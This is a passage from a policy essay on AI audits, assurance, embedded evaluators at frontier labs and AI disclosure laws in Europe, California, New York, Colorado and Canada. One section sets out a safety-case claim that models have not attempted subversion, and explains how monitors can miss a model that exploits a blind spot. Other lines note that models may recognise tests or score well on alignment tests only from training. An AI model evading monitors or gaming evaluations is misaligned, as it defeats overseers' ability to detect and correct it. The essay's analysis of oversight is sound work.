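Audits had a better record than model cards, though an uneven one. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) covers 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, civil-society groups, governments, law firms and consultancies, and reports that companies commissioned about themselves. Only some of this work led to consequences such as a changed product, a fine or a new policy.

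Academics usually reported measurements and rarely attached a demand to them. Among studies that audited a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of the word "bias" and only 14% mentioned accountability. *Gender Shades* led to more change than most audits did, and Birhane and colleagues think an audit is more effective when it names a specific target and asks for a specific response.

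By their account, journalists achieved the most. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two American news organisations, helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating donated livers that favoured rich, urban patients. They also contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing. Campaigners and lawyers acting for harmed people often got results too. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction that stopped an algorithm from cutting welfare for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal non-profit Foxglove helped to overturn the algorithm that had graded school-leavers' A-levels. Both of these cases are contestation in the full sense, because the people affected got the decisions stopped or reversed.

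Consultancies hired by the companies they audit had the fewest demonstrable results. HireVue, which sells recruitment software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. HireVue later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused the company of misrepresenting the auditors' findings. Some consultancies also sell audits to employers that need them under New York City's law on hiring software. Auditors on a company's own staff get better access, often before launch, but they may fail to persuade managers to act, and the company can censor their findings or retaliate against them.

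This ranking of auditors is less reliable than it looks, because Birhane and colleagues gathered hundreds of academic studies but picked a few prominent organisations to represent each of the other fields. ProPublica is prominent partly because its investigations had results, and an average newspaper story about an algorithm may change as little as an average conference paper. Academic work can also take years to have an effect. Still, a striking number of the successes involved a court, a regulator or a government department that could order a change.

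### How far the first premise holds

Researchers designed the early model cards and datasheets mainly to help developers and customers avoid causing harm. They also wanted to expose discrimination and hoped that the people it affected would find the documents useful, but they gave a harmed person no right to an answer. The documents were therefore built for contestation only in a weak sense. That description fits the outside audits much better, because they put companies under real pressure and some helped people overturn decisions.

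Anyone who argues that harmed people have since lost a tool should therefore say which one. The best candidates are published error rates for separate groups and the work of outside auditors. A general decline of the model card would be a smaller loss, since most cards on Hugging Face in 2022 had no section on limitations.

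## Assurance: what it promises, how it works and who relies on it

The researchers who tested face-recognition programs in 2018 did not need anyone's permission. Many of the outsiders who now examine frontier models work in the developer's offices, on terms the developer has agreed to, and their readers mostly want to know whether the company has its risks under control. Accountants call this kind of work assurance and define it fairly precisely.

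### What an assurer promises

In financial auditing, an assurance job involves three parties. The responsible party, usually a company's management, makes a statement, such as the annual accounts. The assurer, who must be independent of the company, checks the statement. The intended users, mainly shareholders and lenders, rely on the assurer because they can't go through the books themselves. The assurer needs enough evidence to support a conclusion and criteria to check the statement against, which for accounts are the published accounting standards. She then writes a report that includes her level of confidence.

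International auditing standards recognise two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor gives the opinion that the accounts meet the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that she found nothing to suggest that they don't. Accountants now apply the same two levels to other subjects, such as carbon emissions and computer security.

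A person the company has harmed has no role in this arrangement unless she is one of the intended users. Accountability in Bovens's sense differs because the company must explain its conduct to a forum that can judge it.

| | Accountability | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | A forum such as a court or an ombudsman, sometimes because a harmed person complained | Intended users such as investors, insurers and regulators, who rely on an assurer |
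| What question? | Why did you do this, and was it acceptable? | Does the company or system meet the stated criteria? |
| Who sees the evidence? | The forum, and often the person who complained | The assurer, usually in confidence |
| What form does the answer take? | An explanation, further questions and a judgement | A conclusion with a level of confidence |
| What follows? | Possibly a penalty, a remedy or a change in the rules | The users decide whether to invest, insure, buy or approve |

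Assurance and public accountability can support each other. A regulator who reads an assurance report may ask her own questions, and a lawyer may use the report in court if she can get it. Assurance can also lead a company to fix a fault before it hurts anyone. But assurers check general statements, so a person who wants to know whether a system treated her wrongly will rarely find the answer in their reports.

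### How a true conclusion can leave a group out

Suppose a company states that its filter catches at least 85% of threatening messages. An assurer tests it on 10,000 such messages, 9,000 targeting people in group A and 1,000 targeting people in group B.

| | Threats in the test | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 8,100 | 900 | 90% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
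| Both groups | 10,000 | 8,700 | 1,300 | 87% |

The assurer concludes that the filter meets the threshold. Her conclusion is true, but it doesn't show how well the filter protects group B, even though a threat against one of its members is four times as likely to get through. The average mostly reflects the larger group. If the filter caught 95% of the threats against group A, it could miss every threat against group B and still pass with an average of 85.5%.

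The assurer did her job properly, but the criterion was flawed. Had the company promised to catch 85% of threats against each group, it would have failed the same test. So assurance can cover unequal treatment if somebody sets thresholds for groups. These thresholds make testing more expensive because the assurer needs plenty of cases from even the smallest group. A catch rate of 60% measured on only 50 messages, for example, is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Somebody also has to choose the groups, and may leave one out. The judges in the 1976 General Motors case considered women and Black workers but overlooked Black women.

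Whoever writes the assurance criteria largely decides which harms an assurer will find. A standard-setting body writes them for company accounts, but frontier AI developers still write many of their own.

### The proposal for frontier AI audits

The frontier audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would give developers somewhat less control over the criteria. Auditors would check a developer against applicable regulations and industry best practice as well as its own safety policies, and they could choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company picked. In the filter example, an auditor could report the figure for group B even if the company had promised only an average.

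The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, in which a system harms someone because it pursues the wrong goal or performs unreliably;
- information security, including theft of a model or of users' data;
- emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that make self-harm easier.

The last category and much of the second are well outside catastrophic risk as most safety frameworks define it. The paper's summary gives false medical information and faulty code, but not discrimination, as examples of failures that developers already have to prevent. An auditor could treat a product that works worse for Black users as an example of unreliable performance, but she would have to think to look for it.

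Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use. Level 1 matches the best practice of early 2026 and is their recommended minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, which gives auditors more access to confidential information and depends less on the company's word, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important, which is more than financial auditors normally promise.

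Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as model internals, training processes and governance records. The public could get a summary or a redacted report, while the full version would go to the company's board and executives and in some cases to regulators. A developer may change its model within days of an audit, so auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse once those conditions were no longer met.

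According to the paper's introduction, outsiders bear the effects of AI systems they have little ability to "scrutinize or contest". The proposal would do much to address the lack of scrutiny, since an expert would scrutinise the company on their behalf. It would do much less to help them contest the systems. Affected people appear among those who should benefit from safer systems, but the summary describes no way for them to complain to the auditor or get an answer from her.

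Some of the paper's contributors also have an interest in the market its proposal would create. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. People who do this work know the most about it, so their interest is no reason to reject the proposal, but it may help explain why the paper offers more to investors and insurers than to people with a grievance.

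### One claim in a safety case

An assurer can work faster if the company has set out its reasoning in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

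A safety case consists of claims, arguments for them and evidence for each step of the arguments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research is now examining one such claim at OpenAI: that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Subversion here means trying to undermine the methods that keep a model or its successors under control. A simple argument for the claim could have three steps.

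| Step | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors cover all internal use of the models | A list of every place where staff run the models, compared with the monitoring logs | A team runs a model on a system without a monitor |
| The monitors would flag an attempt | Tests in which people plant fake attempts and count the flags | A model uses a method that the testers did not think of |
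| No flag so far was a real attempt | Investigators' notes on each flag | An investigator mistakes a real attempt for a bug |

The second step shows why evidence needs interpretation. Suppose the monitors flag 95% of the planted attempts. If a model made three real attempts and each had an independent 5% chance of going unnoticed, the chance of missing all three would be 1 in 8,000. But a model that had found a blind spot in the monitors would presumably use it every time, so all three would go unnoticed. The 95% detection rate is consistent with both cases, so the reader has to judge which is more realistic.

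The format is useful because a critic can point to the step she rejects. It also works for risks that are not catastrophic. A company could claim that its filter protects group B as well as it protects group A, and the evidence would be much easier to collect than evidence about catastrophic risk.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get access to a model only shortly before its release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access is too late and too limited. A dangerous model could do damage inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Evaluators have therefore asked to work inside the companies while the models are still in training.

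Anthropic began to allow this in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit, and gives the company's conditions for an evaluator's independence, such as holding no equity in the company it evaluates. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

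Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because safeguards may not keep pace with faster development. According to the study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

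The access nevertheless led to a disagreement that outsiders would probably not have discovered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public and confidential versions of that risk report also differed in tone. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, the central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Both versions are defensible, but the difference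 matters because a factor of two was a threshold, and only the version METR's staff read showed how close Anthropic was to it.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

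Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. It covers computing costs but pays Transluce no fee. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The public therefore learns least about the unreleased models, which were a main reason for putting assessors inside the companies.

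Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI and write two public reports. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's staff may publish what they learn in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Goodfire's main readers, by contrast, are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

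These terms give readers the outsider's account of what she could not see or publish, which a redacted document usually lacks. They do not give the assessors any power over the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank supervisor's authority comes from the state. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw.

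The objection about authority is hard to answer, since a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as both sides want it. The bad publicity from ending it would be a real but mild consequence. The objection about social ties is weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company. Transluce makes a more modest claim for the whole practice, writing that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

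### What investors and insurers need to know

Readers who rely on assurance want different things from it, so one report can't serve them all. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, distinguish investors, who need to know how AI affects a company's finances, from governments, which need to know its effects on society and the economy. Civil-society groups need information about a company's effects on people to campaign on those people's behalf.

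Wallace works for Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops guidance on responsible AI, and Allison-Hope advises it. In 2026 Partnership on AI published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. They are meant to help companies identify material information. In formal reporting, information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users.

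On this definition, a fact can be material to one reader but not to another. The filter's 60% catch rate for group B would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use a platform on which she receives threats. It would matter to a shareholder only if it could cost the company money, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Allison-Hope and Wallace cite the public backlash against data centres as a case where opposition became a business risk, and they expect more of this as AI changes other industries. They are probably right about harms that many people notice, but a group that is small, poor or unaware of the problem is less likely to cause a backlash.

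Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay for some of the damage. They have pushed for safety standards before. In the 1890s American fire insurers, worried about electrical wiring, supported the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, and its work made homes safer even for people who never read a test report. The AI Underwriting Company hopes to do the same for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1. Auditors test an agent against the standard, and the results help set the terms of its insurance.

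Many insurers would rather avoid AI risk, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. An insurer that excludes AI failures has no reason to ask for audits, because it does not have to pay for those failures. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject the exclusion requests quickly, and public agencies to require the frontier developers they buy from to have explicit cover for AI risks.

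Liability insurance normally pays only when the policyholder owes somebody money, so an insurer's interest in a harm depends on whether the victims can win compensation. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, and an insurer covering such claims would have good reason to ask how often a police force makes false matches. If the people in group B had no legal claim over the threats that the filter missed, those threats would cost the insurer nothing. Insurance can therefore strengthen existing legal accountability, but it is a poor substitute for it.

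These audiences are some evidence for the second premise, that companies now write for regulators, customers, investors and insurers. The evidence is stronger for audit reports, whose full versions go to boards and officials, than for system cards, which anyone can read. The change is also smaller than it seems, because the 2019 model card was already meant for policymakers and corporate buyers, among others.

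### Secrecy, comfort and evidence

Companies have decent reasons for keeping evidence confidential. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information would help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails can show people how to defeat it. If an auditor publishes her test questions, developers can train their models to pass the test. Brundage and colleagues add that laypeople would often misread the raw evidence, and that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and to the security testers they pay to break into their systems. For many dangerous capabilities, a trustworthy expert with full access will probably tell the public more than a company would publish.

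But this reasoning is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A table of error rates by race and sex would not help anyone build a weapon, and rivals would learn little from it about how the company trains its models. A company that withholds such a table is more likely to be protecting its reputation.

Even when there are good reasons for secrecy, outsiders have to trust the auditor, and Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, thought people did so too readily. He wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors usually examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work and seldom the work itself, so the organisation learns to produce records that auditors can check. In his view, the audit becomes a ritual. Its short, standardised conclusion reassures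 readers but gives them too little information to start a debate, and when an audited organisation fails, people usually demand more audits.

Much of Power's argument applies to AI. An audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework is an audit of a control system, and a company with a weak framework could pass it. Of the groups that Birhane and colleagues reviewed, consultancies had the fewest demonstrable results, which also seems to fit his argument. Brundage and colleagues fear that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and propose a body to audit the auditors, which Power would probably have seen as another layer of the same kind of auditing.

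His critique fits METR's work at Anthropic less well, because a report gives readers little comfort when it says that a warning threshold may already have been crossed and that most of the best evidence is missing. More generally, the charge that audits are rituals is hard to test, because outsiders can't distinguish an audit that prevented a disaster from one that made no difference.

Ajeya Cotra of METR has a different worry about audits of the risk that people lose control of AI. Auditors can verify only claims precise enough to be false, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Audits of this risk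 therefore lack both the statement and the criteria that the accountants' scheme requires.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence first, and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they rarely share in private for legal and social reasons. Independent scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but don't profit from moving fast, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, because they can spot careless or overly friendly work when a report includes its evidence. This last benefit partly answers Power, since readers who can check an auditor's reasoning have less need to be comforted.

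She accepts that nobody will achieve this completely. When her colleagues at METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they described their methods but did not publish their prompts or code. Even an evaluator that believes in publishing evidence needs the company's permission, and METR's report on Anthropic's research, published six weeks after her essay, left out most of its best evidence.

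The public Cotra has in mind is mainly scientists and rival developers. Her argument is about loss of control, and it is weaker for harms that researchers already know how to measure. By the time police arrested Robert Williams, NIST had published false-match rates by race for many face-recognition algorithms, so a developer that wanted assurance on how its product treats different groups would not have to wait for new science.

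## What the law makes companies disclose, and to whom

The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic are there by invitation. But since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI have also had legal duties to document their models, first in the European Union and then in California. Separate laws cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Each law has to specify who receives a document and who can act if it is missing or false, so these laws should show whether companies now write for regulators and business customers rather than for the people their systems harm.

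### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company that offers a general-purpose model must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model. If asked, it must give this documentation to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising AI. It must also give companies that build products on the model a shorter set of documents about the model's abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data.

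The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They publish summaries only when doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive material.

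The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale damage to fundamental rights, and a breach of laws that protect those rights can be a serious incident even if nobody is injured. But the Code lists only four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but discrimination gets a full assessment only if the developer itself identifies it as a systemic risk.

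Signing is voluntary, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes the codes' legal effect as "limited". A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model have an explicit right to complain to the AI Office about its developer. Anyone else who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to give them a decision.

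### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

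*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), available in AGORA, sets two conditions for a catastrophic risk. First, a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Second, the model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A model that led a thousand banks to refuse mortgages to Black applicants would meet neither condition. Sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations with a chatbot would probably not count either, because they are not a single incident.

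Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. Part of this report resembles the opening of a 2019 model card, with the model's intended uses, restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. They must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains all this meets the reporting requirement. The law doesn't require developers to report error rates by group or to answer people who contact them.

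Other documents go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to it within fifteen days. Both are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. In their public documents, companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must generally describe what they removed and why.

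Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, but it is only required to review the reports from developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a missing or false document, for at most $1 million per violation. In Europe, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $300 million. The only private individuals who can sue under SB 53 are employees who work on critical safety risks and whose employer has silenced or punished them for raising concerns.

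*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism is fair, because the law requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but not to hire any. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft also noted that the bill set no particular standard and only required developers to explain what they do. Still, these frameworks used to be voluntary, and a large developer that breaks its own now breaks the law.

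*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts advising Newsom, proposed that the state collect reports of harm after models are released, partly so that existing regulators could find gaps in their powers. Its contributors included Deborah Raji, who led the work on internal audits and the repeat test of face-analysis software. SB 53 adopted incident reporting, but only for a short list of incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a second California Assembly analysis.

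New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and almost the same list of public and confidential documents as California's law.

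New York's act is stricter in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. The filings go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can add disclosure requirements by regulation. But the act states that it creates no private right of action, so an individual can't sue a company for violating it. It also leaves large developers free to argue that somebody else caused the harm. Another bill would have the office set minimum standards for safety frameworks. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists it as in committee since May.

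### European rights that are hard to use

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. These rules would give a harmed person much more information to use. Developers must check their data for bias and give customers instructions that include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. This reporting requirement is the nearest equivalent in European law to the disaggregated evaluation on a 2019 model card. Organisations that use high-risk systems to make decisions about people must tell those people that they are using them.

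Public bodies and some private firms, such as lenders that score credit, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use the system. The assessment identifies the people likely to be affected, the harms they might suffer and the arrangements for complaints. The organisation then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but July's amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

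The rights to complain and to receive an explanation are in a different chapter of the Act and, on the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, have applied since 2 August 2026. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that made it what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But she may not know that a system was used, because the duty to tell her has been postponed to December 2027. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed too, so an employer could argue that its hiring software is not yet legally high-risk, though it isn't clear whether a court would agree. If software alone made the decision, she can meanwhile use the EU's data protection law, which since 2018 has given people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions and, in most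 cases, to human intervention.

The delay also means that equality bodies can ask to see companies' documentation on high-risk systems before companies have to write most of it. The amending regulation lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but postpones their duty to look for it.

### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed what was then the most ambitious American law on automated decisions, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Robert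 Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The remaining disclosures are mostly for the person affected by the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with some exemptions. Organisations must notify people that they use such technology. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must give her a plain description of the technology's role within thirty days. She can then ask for the system's name, version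 and developer, which she would need to find its model card. She can also have factual errors in her data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and may not simply defer to it.

The developer has to tell its business customers about intended uses, known harmful uses, types of training data and known limitations. This is much of what a model card contains, apart from test results, but the law does not require the developer to publish it.

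Again, only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and until 2030 most companies will first get sixty days to correct a violation. But the act clarifies who is liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, which people can still use. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the organisation that used the system, and contracts that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other are generally void. This should help with the problem of many hands. The act would not have helped Robert Williams, since policing is not on the list.

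Colorado's 2024 act already included rights to reasons, correction and an appeal. When legislators rewrote it, they kept versions of these individual rights to contest decisions but dropped the risk-management duties that made companies look for discrimination in advance. The change was still a loss for people who never suspect that a decision about them was discriminatory.

### Hiring audits in New York City

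New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires the disclosure most like the error tables published in 2019. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance. The main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects white men most often, at 30%, and selects 18% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.6. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a lower ratio can still comply.

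In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

That low number doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule people's conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, and outsiders can't tell whether an employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count or is ignoring the law. An employer with poor results also has a reason to read the law narrowly, since a published ratio might bring a discrimination suit, while a first violation costs at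 most $500.

A rejected candidate therefore learns very little from the absence of an audit. The absence would be informative only if the city required employers to declare whether they use such software.

### Canada's public register

Canada's federal government disclosed its own use of AI in November 2025, when it published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* examined every entry. The register lists each system's purpose, main users, developer and data sources, so a person could learn that a department uses a particular system. But the study found that the entries obscure how much discretion staff have, what training they receive and how they deal with uncertain results. Someone refused a benefit would want to know these details, because if an official could have departed from the software's recommendation, the complaint is partly about the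 official.

The study calls the result "visibility without contestability", which may be a little harsh. Government staff use 86% of the systems internally for efficiency, and many of these probably make no decision that an outsider would want to contest. Some of the missing information may also exist elsewhere, because a separate Canadian directive from 2019 requires agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems. The study analysed what departments wrote, not what they did. Its criticism is strongest for the minority of systems that affect the public directly.

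### Two regimes

Of the seven sets of rules in the table, the first three depend on how powerful a model is or how much computing went into it, and the other four depend on what an organisation uses a system for.

| Rules | Who receives the documents | Who enforces them | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Mostly the AI Office; also companies that build on the model; summaries for the public | European Commission | In force; fines possible since August |
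| California SB 53 | The public; confidential filings to an emergency agency | Attorney General | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The public; confidential filings to a financial regulator | Attorney General; the regulator for registration and fees | Starts January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Customers, authorities and people subject to decisions | Mostly national authorities | Most duties postponed to December 2027; rights to complain and to an explanation apply |
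| Colorado SB 26-189 | People subject to decisions; business customers | Attorney General | Starts January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Job candidates and the public | City consumer and worker agency | In force |
| Canada's federal register | The public | The study describes no way to contest an entry | Published November 2025 |

"Replaced" therefore misdescribes the law. The frontier laws did not repeal any duty to inform harmed people, and the laws on automated decisions still require disclosure to them. Even for frontier models, the second premise is only partly right. California and New York make developers publish a good deal, but officials get information that the public does not, and only officials can penalise a company that breaks the rules. Investors and insurers influence the documents through the market, since neither state law was written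 with them in mind.

The rules for frontier models have mostly arrived on schedule, while Europe has postponed its main protections against unfair decisions and Colorado has weakened its own. This timing gives the critics better support for their distraction argument, but the reasons on record for Europe's delay and Colorado's changes have little to do with catastrophic risk. Europe was waiting for technical standards, and Goodwin attributes Colorado's retreat to worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The frontier laws were also easier to pass because they require less of fewer companies. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

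### Harmed by a general-purpose model

Suppose a landlord in Denver pastes rental applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks it to rank the applicants. Colorado's new law exempts chatbots that nobody markets or intends for such decisions, if their terms of use forbid that use. The landlord does intend this use, so the exemption probably won't protect him, and from January he would have to tell a rejected applicant what part the chatbot played. The developer wouldn't have to explain to either of them how the chatbot ranks people, because it never sold the chatbot for that purpose. The applicant could find out the chatbot's name and perhaps sue the landlord for discrimination, but the developer, which knows the most about the system, would not be part of the case.

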